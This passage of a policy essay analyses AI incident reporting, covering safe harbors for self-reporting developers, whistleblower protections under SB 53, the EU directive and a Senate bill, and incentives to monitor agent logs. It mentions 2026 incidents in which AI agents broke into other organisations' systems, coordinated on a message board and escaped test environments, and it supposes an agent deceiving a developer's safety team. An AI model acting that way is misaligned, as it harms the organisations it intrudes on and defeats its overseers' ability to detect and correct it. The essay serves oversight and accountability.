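Toffel and Short (2011) asked in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* whether companies that report their own violations police themselves better afterwards. They used records of industrial plants regulated under the Clean Air Act to compare plants that had reported violations under the policy with similar plants that hadn't. Regulators paid less attention to plants that had reported themselves. Even so, these plants improved their compliance and environmental performance compared with the others, which suggests that regulators were right to scrutinize them less.

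This is encouraging, but plants chose whether to report. A plant with a new, more careful manager might have reported its violations and cleaned up even without a safe harbor. Fewer inspections also give regulators fewer chances to find violations, which can make a plant's compliance look better than it is. That problem is less likely to explain the improvement in environmental performance. The study is fairly good evidence that a self-report can be a sign of real effort, and weaker evidence that the discount caused the effort.

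Other research by Short and Toffel suggests that the discount wouldn't work well alone. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that plants were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. In a 2010 study, they found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, and that companies with poor records were less likely to keep them. This is a problem for AI because no authority inspects developers' logs, so a safe harbor would have to work mostly without the threat of enforcement.

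Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned that firms might confess to small violations to distract from large ones. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), they compared self-reported violations with those the EPA had found by ordinary enforcement, and found that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Companies were more likely to report paperwork failures and less likely to report illegal emissions. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), Stafford found that sites that reported their own violations of hazardous waste law were less likely to be inspected later, and that they might be able to exploit this by disclosing strategically.

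For AI, the equivalent would be a developer that reports dozens of agents reaching websites they shouldn't have, but not the one agent that deceived the developer's safety team. An authority could guard against this by choosing its inspections regardless of how many incidents a developer has reported. It could also withdraw every discount a developer has received if it later finds that the developer hid something serious.

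### The proposals for AI

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI, recommends trying safe harbors to get candid, early reports. A trial seems sensible because the evidence from other fields is suggestive at best. The brief's other recommendations would make a safe harbor harder to abuse. They include mandatory reporting of near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, independent investigations of the more serious incidents, and checks that developers have made the repairs they planned. A developer that claimed leniency for a vague or selective report would then risk having investigators contradict it.

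Under the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, participating organizations would exchange findings, mainly about AI security incidents, and might later publish some of them. A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted the proposal in August 2026 for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects. Accascina's main criticism in CircleID is that SAFE has no counterpart to NASA. Governments and standards bodies would take part only as "non-controlling observers". He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, and he doesn't think the company involved should be the only judge of what is safe to publish. A private exchange can promise its members confidentiality, but only a legislature or an authority can waive a penalty, so SAFE can't offer the waiver that makes pilots file reports.

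*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "safe harbor" for two kinds of protection. The one mentioned earlier, for companies that audit themselves, resembles the EPA's policy. The other, the paper's main recommendation on the subject, would protect good-faith safety researchers, and auditors who follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability. This could bring more incidents to light, because a researcher who tests a model without permission may currently fear a lawsuit. But it would give the developer no new reason to report.

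Dean Ball's plan goes furthest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government body license private organizations to set safety standards and audit developers against them, for example once a year. A developer that chose to join and kept its certificate would be immune from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. For the largest harms, such as those above $500 million in property damage, Ball suggested that lawmakers could reduce the immunity to a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut, or remove it entirely.

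The immunity Ball proposed would not have covered the break-ins of 2026. He excluded harm from a developer's own use of its models, and wrote that a developer should probably face liability if its model escaped from a test environment and started defrauding people. His plan matters more for cases like the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, in which a user caused the harm. In those cases, it would take away victims' claim against the developer. They could still sue the user, but users rarely have much money.

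The immunity also depends on certification rather than on reporting incidents. It would give a developer a reason to report only if the private organization certifying it required reporting, and developers, who could choose among competing organizations, might pick one that did not. Ball answers that the government could revoke a careless organization's license, which would end the immunity of every developer it had certified. That threat is strong, but perhaps too strong for a government to carry out against an organization that certifies several major developers.

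Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a related weakness. It bans certain harmful uses of AI and gives companies a defense if they find a violation through their own testing, including deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. This should encourage companies to look for violations, but they can use the defense without having told anyone what they found.

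### Which of the 2026 incidents would have qualified?

The EPA's conditions are a convenient test because they are meant to exclude companies that confess only when they are about to be caught. Anthropic would probably have met them for its first three break-ins, because it found the break-ins itself and disclosed them within a week, before any outsider had noticed.

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach would not have qualified, because the victim and the police already knew about the attack. The wiki episode probably would not have qualified either, unless OpenAI told an authority well before the story broke.

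*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two other cases. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after finding out before it told the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI's report would have missed a 21-day deadline, and Google's public statement would have come too late to count as voluntary.

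On this reading, a strict safe harbor would have rewarded the company that went looking for incidents, and it would have excluded most of the late disclosures. It might also have changed what OpenAI did in Australia. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. A discount that expired after 21 days would have given it a reason to send those findings, as long as it could correct them later without losing the discount.

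Two of the EPA's conditions would need changes. The rule against repeat violations could penalize a developer for searching thoroughly. If Anthropic had received a discount in July, the rule might have denied it one for the closely related break-in it found in August. An authority could treat everything a developer finds in old logs as one case, and apply the rule only to incidents that happen after the developer has had time to fix the fault. The exclusion for serious harm also matters more for AI, because the state laws mostly require reports only after deaths, injuries or enormous damage. If a safe harbor excluded those incidents and covered only what the laws make reportable, almost nothing would qualify. A safe harbor would make more sense for near misses and lesser incidents like the break-ins.

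A report would also have to be complete. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that it remains unclear whether the law required a report. If it didn't, the case shows a difficulty with voluntary reports, because a developer that is investigated after reporting something it could have kept to itself will be more hesitant to report next time. But if an authority accepts any report, however incomplete, developers will tell it very little.

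### From a warning to an offer of leniency

The White House threatened AI developers before it considered leniency. On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic's disclosures about government systems, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force described reporting as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Federal law imposes no general duty to report such incidents, so it isn't clear what a company would have violated by staying silent.

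The administration was relying heavily on liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that courts have set few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm, and that existing law may not be strong enough. For example, the main federal anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intended the unauthorized access.

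The value of a safe harbor depends on how much developers would otherwise owe victims, which is still uncertain. If they would owe little, immunity won't bring in many reports. But if it turns out they would have owed a great deal, lawmakers who grant immunity now will have excused far more liability than they intended. That is an argument for starting with waivers that expire, or for waiting until courts have decided a few cases.

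At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. Emil Michael, a senior defense official and a vice chair of the task force, took on the job of building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

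On November 12, Trump's AI task force discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Michael separately described progress on national standards for AI developers' reports of their own incidents. The task force then recommended that federal agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The newsletter said the flexibility was for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks.

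*IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French technology news site LeMagIT, interpreted the advice differently. It reported that the task force was encouraging regulators to be lenient with AI companies whose own models carry out cyberattacks. The American accounts suggest that the task force more likely had victims in mind, but a developer can also be a victim. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's, so OpenAI could have described itself as a company affected by an AI-driven attack. Unless agencies explicitly exclude developers, a developer might claim leniency for reporting damage its own model did to others.

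Even for companies that it clearly covers, such advice has narrow effects:

- It doesn't bind the agencies, which can decide how much flexibility to give or refuse to give any.
- It doesn't stop victims or shareholders from suing, and they could use a voluntary report as evidence unless a statute prevented it.
- It doesn't bind the states. California could still fine a developer under SB 53, or sue under its older consumer protection laws as it has sued OpenAI.
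- It may not last long enough. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties, so a company would want a written promise that covers its report for good, and not just for the first year.

At best, the advice moves a developer to the table's row with a 25% threshold, and only for federal regulators. Only Congress could do more at the federal level. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law that Congress let lapse and then revived, does protect companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats. But it is due to expire again on December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The law also covers signs of an attack and defenses against it, so it would not obviously protect a developer's account of how its own model misbehaved.

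### What happens to deterrence and to the victims?

A safe harbor can make incidents cheaper for developers that had planned to hide them. In the first example, a developer with a 20% chance of outsiders finding out kept quiet, at an expected cost of $20.2 million. If a safe harbor cuts the cost of reporting to $15 million, the developer reports, but each incident costs it about a quarter less, so it has less reason to prevent the next one. A smaller discount that left the cost of reporting at $20 million would still get the developer to report and would keep nearly all of the deterrent. Guerrero and Innes found that sweeping immunity under state environmental laws raised toxic pollution, which is a reason to avoid larger discounts than necessary.

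The right discount is harder to calculate in practice because it depends on how likely outsiders are to find out about the incident, which the authority doesn't know. The authority could offer a larger discount for incidents that left no trace outside the company and a smaller one for break-ins that a victim would probably notice. A developer could exaggerate somewhat how well hidden an incident had been, but the authority could often check the claim against logs and the victim's records.

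A safe harbor may reduce harm overall even if it weakens deterrence a little, because a developer that reports a fault will usually have to correct it, and others can check for it. This argument is much weaker for a developer that would have reported and repaired the fault without the safe harbor.

The loss to victims is more serious. A safe harbor limited to fines avoids it but, as the table shows, won't bring in many more reports when lawsuits make up most of the cost. Lawmakers who want to protect developers from damages could require them to compensate victims some other way. The EPA's policy already requires companies to remedy the harm they caused. An AI safe harbor could similarly require a developer to pay for a victim's investigation, repairs and direct losses, and protect it only from punitive damages or liability beyond a cap.

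American vaccine law goes further. Since the late 1980s, people who believe a vaccine injured them have had to file a claim with a federal program before they can sue the manufacturer. They don't have to prove to the program that the manufacturer was careless. The program is funded by a tax on each dose and has paid out more than $5 billion. Claimants can reject its decision and sue, but the law bars many of the usual claims. Frontier developers could finance a similar fund through a levy, perhaps with lower rates for those that report incidents early.

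Such a fund would suit AI incidents less well because the victims may not know that an incident happened. Patients know when they had a vaccine, but two of the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure didn't know that anyone had broken in. They could neither have sued nor claimed from a fund, so any immunity would have to depend on the developer telling them first.

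## Can employees and outsiders bring out what a company keeps back?

Penalties, confidentiality and safe harbors all leave the developer to decide whether to tell anyone else about an incident. A whistleblower can report it without the developer's agreement. Even the prospect of whistleblowing can lead a developer to report, because a developer that expects an employee to go to the authorities has a reason to do so first.

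In the earlier example, outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out about an unreported incident, and the developer reports only if that chance is above about 30%. A 13% chance that an employee tells the authorities would close the gap. If ten employees know about the incident and make up their minds independently, each needs only about a 1.4% chance of speaking up. If 100 know, as at Cruise, the figure is 0.14%. (People who work together share the same fears, so in practice each would probably have to be likelier to speak than this.)

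However, employees can mostly report only what somebody in the company has seen, so the threat of a whistleblower discourages a developer from looking for incidents, much as a concealment penalty does. In the example, this threat cuts the value of finding an incident from b − 0.2 to b − 10. The threat of a report from hacked companies or outside researchers doesn't discourage looking in this way, because they can notice an incident whether or not the developer was looking.

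### How OpenAI kept former employees quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI could require departing employees to agree not to criticize the company or risk losing their shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left. Another former employee, William Saunders, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also barred people from telling anyone they had signed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That clause helps explain why outsiders hadn't heard of the practice.

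The news site Vox published the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from the agreement. The company acted under pressure from the press, without an order from any authority.

Kokotajlo then publicly alleged that he had witnessed a breach of internal safety protocols, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) recounts. He told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI approved the test. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

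In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the AI risks that worried them weren't illegal. The Institute for Law and AI writes that the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork helped persuade lawmakers that AI employees needed their own whistleblower law.

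### Whom SB 53 protects

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its fullest protection to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not punish these employees, or bind them by contract to keep quiet, if they have reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
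- The developer has broken SB 53's own rules, for example by failing to report a critical safety incident.

The employee can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press.

It isn't clear how many employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. An older California law protects other employees when they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any law, including SB 53. It would therefore protect a salesperson who reported that the company had missed the 15-day deadline, but not one who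 reported a danger that broke no law.

Large developers must also let covered employees raise these concerns anonymously through an internal channel. The company has to update the employee every month on its response, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. A channel like this could in principle have helped OpenAI, where news of the agents' message board didn't reach the leaders who needed it. But LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to have a retaliation claim. Someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

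Covered employees can report to the attorney general through California's existing whistleblower hotline. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, notes that officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. LawAI is therefore not quite right to criticize the state's outside channels for having no confidentiality requirements, though employees get no similar assurance after that review.

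### What an employee can win

Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can usually find another reason to dismiss someone. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes.

SB 53 makes such cases easier for the employees it covers. They have to show that their report was probably a contributing factor in what happened to them. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order against the developer while the case continues, and must consider whether the developer's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. If the employee wins, the judge can make the developer pay their legal fees. (The executive at OpenAI had raised child-safety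 concerns, which probably wouldn't have met the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.)

LawAI calls the state's penalty for retaliation meager. It is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. A company that retaliates could pay more than $10,000, because the employee can also sue for damages, and a highly paid researcher may have lost a great deal. But this leaves most of the enforcement to the employee.

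### Would SB 53 have protected a warning about the 2026 incidents?

If an OpenAI employee had seen the message board in late May and wanted to tell the attorney general, they would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agents posed a catastrophic risk to qualify under the danger test. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident, which would be difficult to argue from notes that agents had left one another. The employee also couldn't easily have claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 by failing to report, since California later decided that even the break-in at Hugging Face wasn't reportable.

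SB 53 therefore gives employees no right to reveal most of the incidents that a developer may lawfully keep to itself. But any employee can report a developer for making materially misleading public statements about catastrophic risk or ignoring its own published safety framework. An employee who thought the agents were breaking into other people's computers could also try reporting it under the older law, which covers suspected violations of any statute.

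LawAI's other objections to the threshold are persuasive. A danger to 49 people doesn't meet it, and neither does one that might kill hundreds in separate events. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads, and found that those laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. SB 53 does protect covered employees who warn of a catastrophe in advance, though few warnings will meet the standard, so the Public Press went too far in concluding that the law offers no protection before harm occurs.

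### Why California left out contractors and evaluators

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors and board members as well as employees. Lawmakers removed the first two groups in early September 2025, days before the final vote. The committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors among changes made to address opponents' concerns, but doesn't specify those concerns. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details. The Public Press quoted his office as saying that the governor's staff, tech companies, advocacy groups and academics had all taken part in the discussions.

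Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest explanation. He told the outlet that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. Encode also took seriously the developers' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid public disputes with whistleblowers.

Trade secrets are a real concern, but they are a better reason to limit whom workers may tell than to limit which workers may speak. SB 53 directs whistleblowers to officials and exempts their reports from public-records requests. Since 2016, federal law has also protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official to report a suspected legal violation. A contractor who tells the attorney general about a danger is no more likely to leak a model's design than an employee who does the same.

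The exclusion matters because frontier developers often use contractors to test their models. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, an opinion piece in Transformer, Ganz and Koch add that lawmakers cut protection for outside evaluation organizations at the last minute. A developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator, even when mass harm is imminent. Ganz and Koch also argue that SB 53 puts too much of the burden on individuals, because developers don't have to report the specifics of a danger before it causes harm, and employees who report them may be risking their careers.

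### What Europe and Congress offer

The European Union has extended its general whistleblower law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, to violations of the AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The table compares the directive and the text of the Senate bill with SB 53.

| | California, SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
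|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Covers AI Act violations since August 2, 2026 | Proposed; still pending in August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees, with the fullest protection for those who handle critical safety risks | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others with a work connection | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and violations of law | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
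| Whom they can tell | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues | Their organization or an authority, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, managers |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders, legal fees | Set by each country, with the burden of proof on the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

The directive doesn't cover dangers that don't involve breaking the law. That matters less in Europe than in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may well break the law.

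The EU's AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets anyone with a professional connection to a developer send documents anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office has seven working days to acknowledge a report and normally three months to say what it has done in response.

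The tool accepts reports from people outside Europe, but the directive may not protect them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises insiders, says the protection against retaliation covers people whose contracts fall under EU law. Most frontier developers are American. An engineer in San Francisco could send evidence to Brussels, but SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the authorities a covered employee can tell, so anonymity might be the engineer's main defense. Even within Europe, some countries may be slow to implement the extended protection, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that explains the AI Act.

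The federal bill would help American employees more, because it covers dangers far below SB 53's threshold. Twenty-two whistleblower and AI groups support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But *S. 1792*, from the bill tracker Legisletter, shows no action since the bill was referred to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. If the protections don't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

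A different federal proposal could weaken employees' current protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, possibly including SB 53's whistleblower rules, depending on the final wording.

Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's bill but want it to protect outside testers who aren't on a company's payroll, and to state explicitly that taking back someone's equity is retaliation. They also want it to ban agreements that silence employees. The bill only makes these agreements unenforceable, and employees who don't know that will obey them anyway. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, already treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one of its cases in fiscal 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. SB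 53 also bans these contracts, though only for covered employees.

### Does it help to pay whistleblowers?

None of these three laws pays people for reporting, but the SEC's whistleblower program does. If an employee or outsider provides original information that leads to sanctions above $1 million, the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The program began in 2011 and had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024, including $279 million to one person.

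Some of the best evidence that money encourages whistleblowing comes from healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers from fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare cases, but only 14% in other industries. Some of that difference may arise because many healthcare employees can see false bills.

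It is harder to measure whether rewards prevent misconduct, because nobody knows how much goes undetected. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee compared companies that the SEC's program newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies that similar state laws already exposed. They estimated that the program made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, calculates in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that tips accounted for about 70% of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023. This weaker evidence suggests that tips are useful, but it doesn't measure how much fraud they prevented.

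There is less evidence on whether whistleblowers prompt companies to report first. The closest evidence comes from price-fixing, where American authorities promise leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, fitted an economic model to 20 years of federal cases and estimated that the leniency policy had raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the formation of new cartels by 59%. Both figures depend on the model, because nobody can count the cartels that were never caught.

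The Justice Department tried to create a similar race within companies in 2024, when it began paying for tips about certain corporate crimes. Under the original terms, a company that received an internal complaint could still qualify for the most lenient treatment if it reported itself within 120 days, even if the employee had already gone to the department. An AI safe harbor could copy this rule. The EPA's policy, by contrast, gives no discount once a whistleblower has revealed the violation, so it rewards a company for reporting early but gives it little reason to report after that.

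Adding rewards to California's SB 53 wouldn't be enough, because its fines are too small. Even 30% of the maximum fine is $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. A single $1 million fine also wouldn't qualify under the SEC's rule, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million. The EU's maximum fine for OpenAI, about $390 million, could pay for an award of $39 million or more, but the EU has no such program. For now, an AI employee hoping for an award would usually need evidence that the company had misled investors. Such a case is easier to imagine at a listed company such as Alphabet, Google's parent, than at one that has never sold shares to the public.

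Rewards could also tempt people to delay reporting until the incident and the fine have grown, though the SEC can limit this problem by reducing awards for unreasonable delay. More importantly, accounting fraud is usually deliberate, while most of the AI incidents of 2026 seem to have been accidents. Rewarding employees for reporting such incidents is more likely to stop developers from hiding them than to prevent them.

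### What outsiders can see

Outsiders were behind several of the disclosures of 2026, but what they could see differed greatly, and so did their dependence on the developer.

| Source | What they can see | Dependence on the developer | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked companies | Traces on their own systems | Low, unless they are also customers | Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI did |
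| Contracted evaluators | Whatever transcripts and models the developer provides | High | METR and Redwood staff reviewed 18 days of OpenAI's tests |
| Independent researchers | Public websites and released models | Low for public websites, higher for models | Two researchers found the German wiki |
| Journalists | Documents and accounts from insiders | Low, but they need sources | Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the wiki |

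Companies hacked in an AI incident have the strongest reason to report it, but they often don't notice the intrusion or can't tell whose model was involved. Evaluators can see far more, but they have the most to lose by embarrassing the developer. A law could void any contract term that stops an evaluator from reporting a danger to an authority. It would be much harder to stop a developer from choosing a more discreet evaluator next time, unless the law also required outside audits.

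Researchers who test a model without the developer's invitation need an account, which the developer can suspend. Sayidali and colleagues warn that these researchers also risk a lawsuit. But nobody could have stopped the two who found the wiki, since its pages were public.

The Reuters story shows how these sources can work together. The researchers could see what the agents had done, but only people familiar with the matter could tell Reuters that officials had known for weeks. SB 53 might not have protected any employee who spoke to a reporter. The EU directive protects public disclosure in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public or an authority's failure to act on an earlier report. This seems a reasonable compromise because it gives an authority the first chance to respond without letting it keep the information secret.

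Outsiders also need somewhere to send what they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms that developers, security agencies and public databases used for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people stay anonymous. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Someone who found a flaw affecting several companies' models had to report it to each company separately. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues talked to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The FLARE-AI system lets people send one form to several developers, databases and security bodies.

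A shared form should bring in more reports about released models, but it will do little to reveal incidents inside a company. Reporting a flaw to a developer also doesn't oblige the developer to tell anyone else, though the outsider who reported it can later show when the developer learned of it.

### False alarms, leaks and distrust

Any channel that is easy to use will attract bad reports. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI authority would get far fewer, but it would need staff who could tell a real danger from a misunderstanding. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people responded, so the survey may reflect only a small, dissatisfied group.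 The attorney general's office says it is hiring an AI expert.

An honest report can also be wrong because it was made too early. Anthropic had access to all of its own logs and still had to revise its explanation of its break-ins after six weeks. An employee who has seen only a few transcripts is more likely to get something wrong. This is a good reason to send early reports to an authority, which can ask the developer for the rest of the records, rather than make employees wait until they are certain.

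Security leaks could do more lasting damage. A report might describe how agents escaped from a test environment, or where a company stores its model weights. The risk grows with the number of people who may receive the report, and Grassley's bill would let employees report to any member of Congress. Authorities could reduce the risk by offering a secure channel and asking for technical details only when they need them.

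Companies might also respond to whistleblower laws by telling fewer employees about incidents, which would make incidents harder to recognize. But LawAI points out that a developer also has an incentive to tell employees when it has already reported an incident, because they then have less reason to report it themselves.

Evidence from other industries suggests that a company with many internal complaints isn't necessarily badly run. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied reports to internal hotlines at more than 900 American public companies. Companies whose hotlines were used more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements. The study can't show that the hotlines caused this, since well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer rules. But it suggests that a developer whose internal channel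 receives no reports shouldn't assume nothing is wrong.

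## How can rules make a developer look for incidents, and not only report those it finds?

Whistleblowers can report only what somebody in the company has noticed, and legal reporting deadlines start only once the developer learns of an incident. A developer that monitors its models badly can therefore miss incidents, report nothing, and still comply with every reporting law. Arnold and Llerena similarly warned that companies may skip risk assessments if the law sets no minimum standard for them.

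The earlier model can show how strong this motive is. Suppose a project's logs have a 50% chance of containing an incident, and a $1 million search would have an 80% chance of finding it. As before, outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering an unreported incident, exposure is $100 million, a report costs $30 million, and concealing a known incident costs an extra $60 million if outsiders discover it. This example ignores the value of an early repair.

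The developer expects to lose $10 million if it doesn't look for incidents and $15 million if it does: $1 million for the search, $12 million for reporting what it finds, and $2 million for incidents that it misses and outsiders find. It therefore has a financial reason to look only if the expected penalty for not looking exceeds $5 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be too small even if the developer were certain to pay it.

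The table shows the effect of several changes to the rules, with costs in millions of dollars.

| Change to the rules | Cost of not looking | Cost of looking | Does the developer look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | No |
| A fine for poor monitoring, with an expected cost of 6 | 16 | 15 | Yes |
| The penalty of 60 also covers incidents the developer should have found, unless it searched properly | 16 | 15 | Yes |
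| The same, but with no exception for a proper search | 16 | 16.2 | No |
| Auditors have a one-in-four chance of searching the same logs equally well, and what they find becomes public | 18 | 16.6 | Yes |
| The cost of reporting falls to 15 | 10 | 9 | Yes |

The last row is the work of safe harbors and confidentiality. The others make ignorance more expensive.

### Counting what the developer should have known

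Lawmakers could count the reporting deadline from the day a careful company would have learned of an incident. Two American product safety rules come close to this. The Food and Drug Administration normally gives a medical device manufacturer 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, counted from the day any employee learns of it. The manufacturer must also investigate, and include in its report whatever it could find out by contacting the hospital or testing the device. The Consumer Product Safety Commission goes further by treating a company as knowing what it would have known if it had checked complaints with due care. It normally allows ten working days for an investigation.

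Under a rule like the one for medical devices, OpenAI's reporting period would have started in late May, when one team saw the agents' message board, assuming the law covered that behavior. The stricter consumer product rule could also apply to information in a log that nobody had read.

But both rules work best when somebody complains. When a hospital tells a manufacturer that a pump failed, the manufacturer has something to follow up. A company that doesn't know an AI agent has copied its files won't complain. The authority would have to argue that the developer should have searched its logs unprompted, and the developer would answer that no standard specified how often to search. If the developer had kept no logs, nobody could show what a search would have found.

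As the table's third and fourth rows suggest, searching may not be worth the effort if a developer that searches and misses the incident faces the same penalty as one that never searches. The rule therefore needs an exception for developers that search properly, and someone has to define a proper search.

### Minimum monitoring and record-keeping

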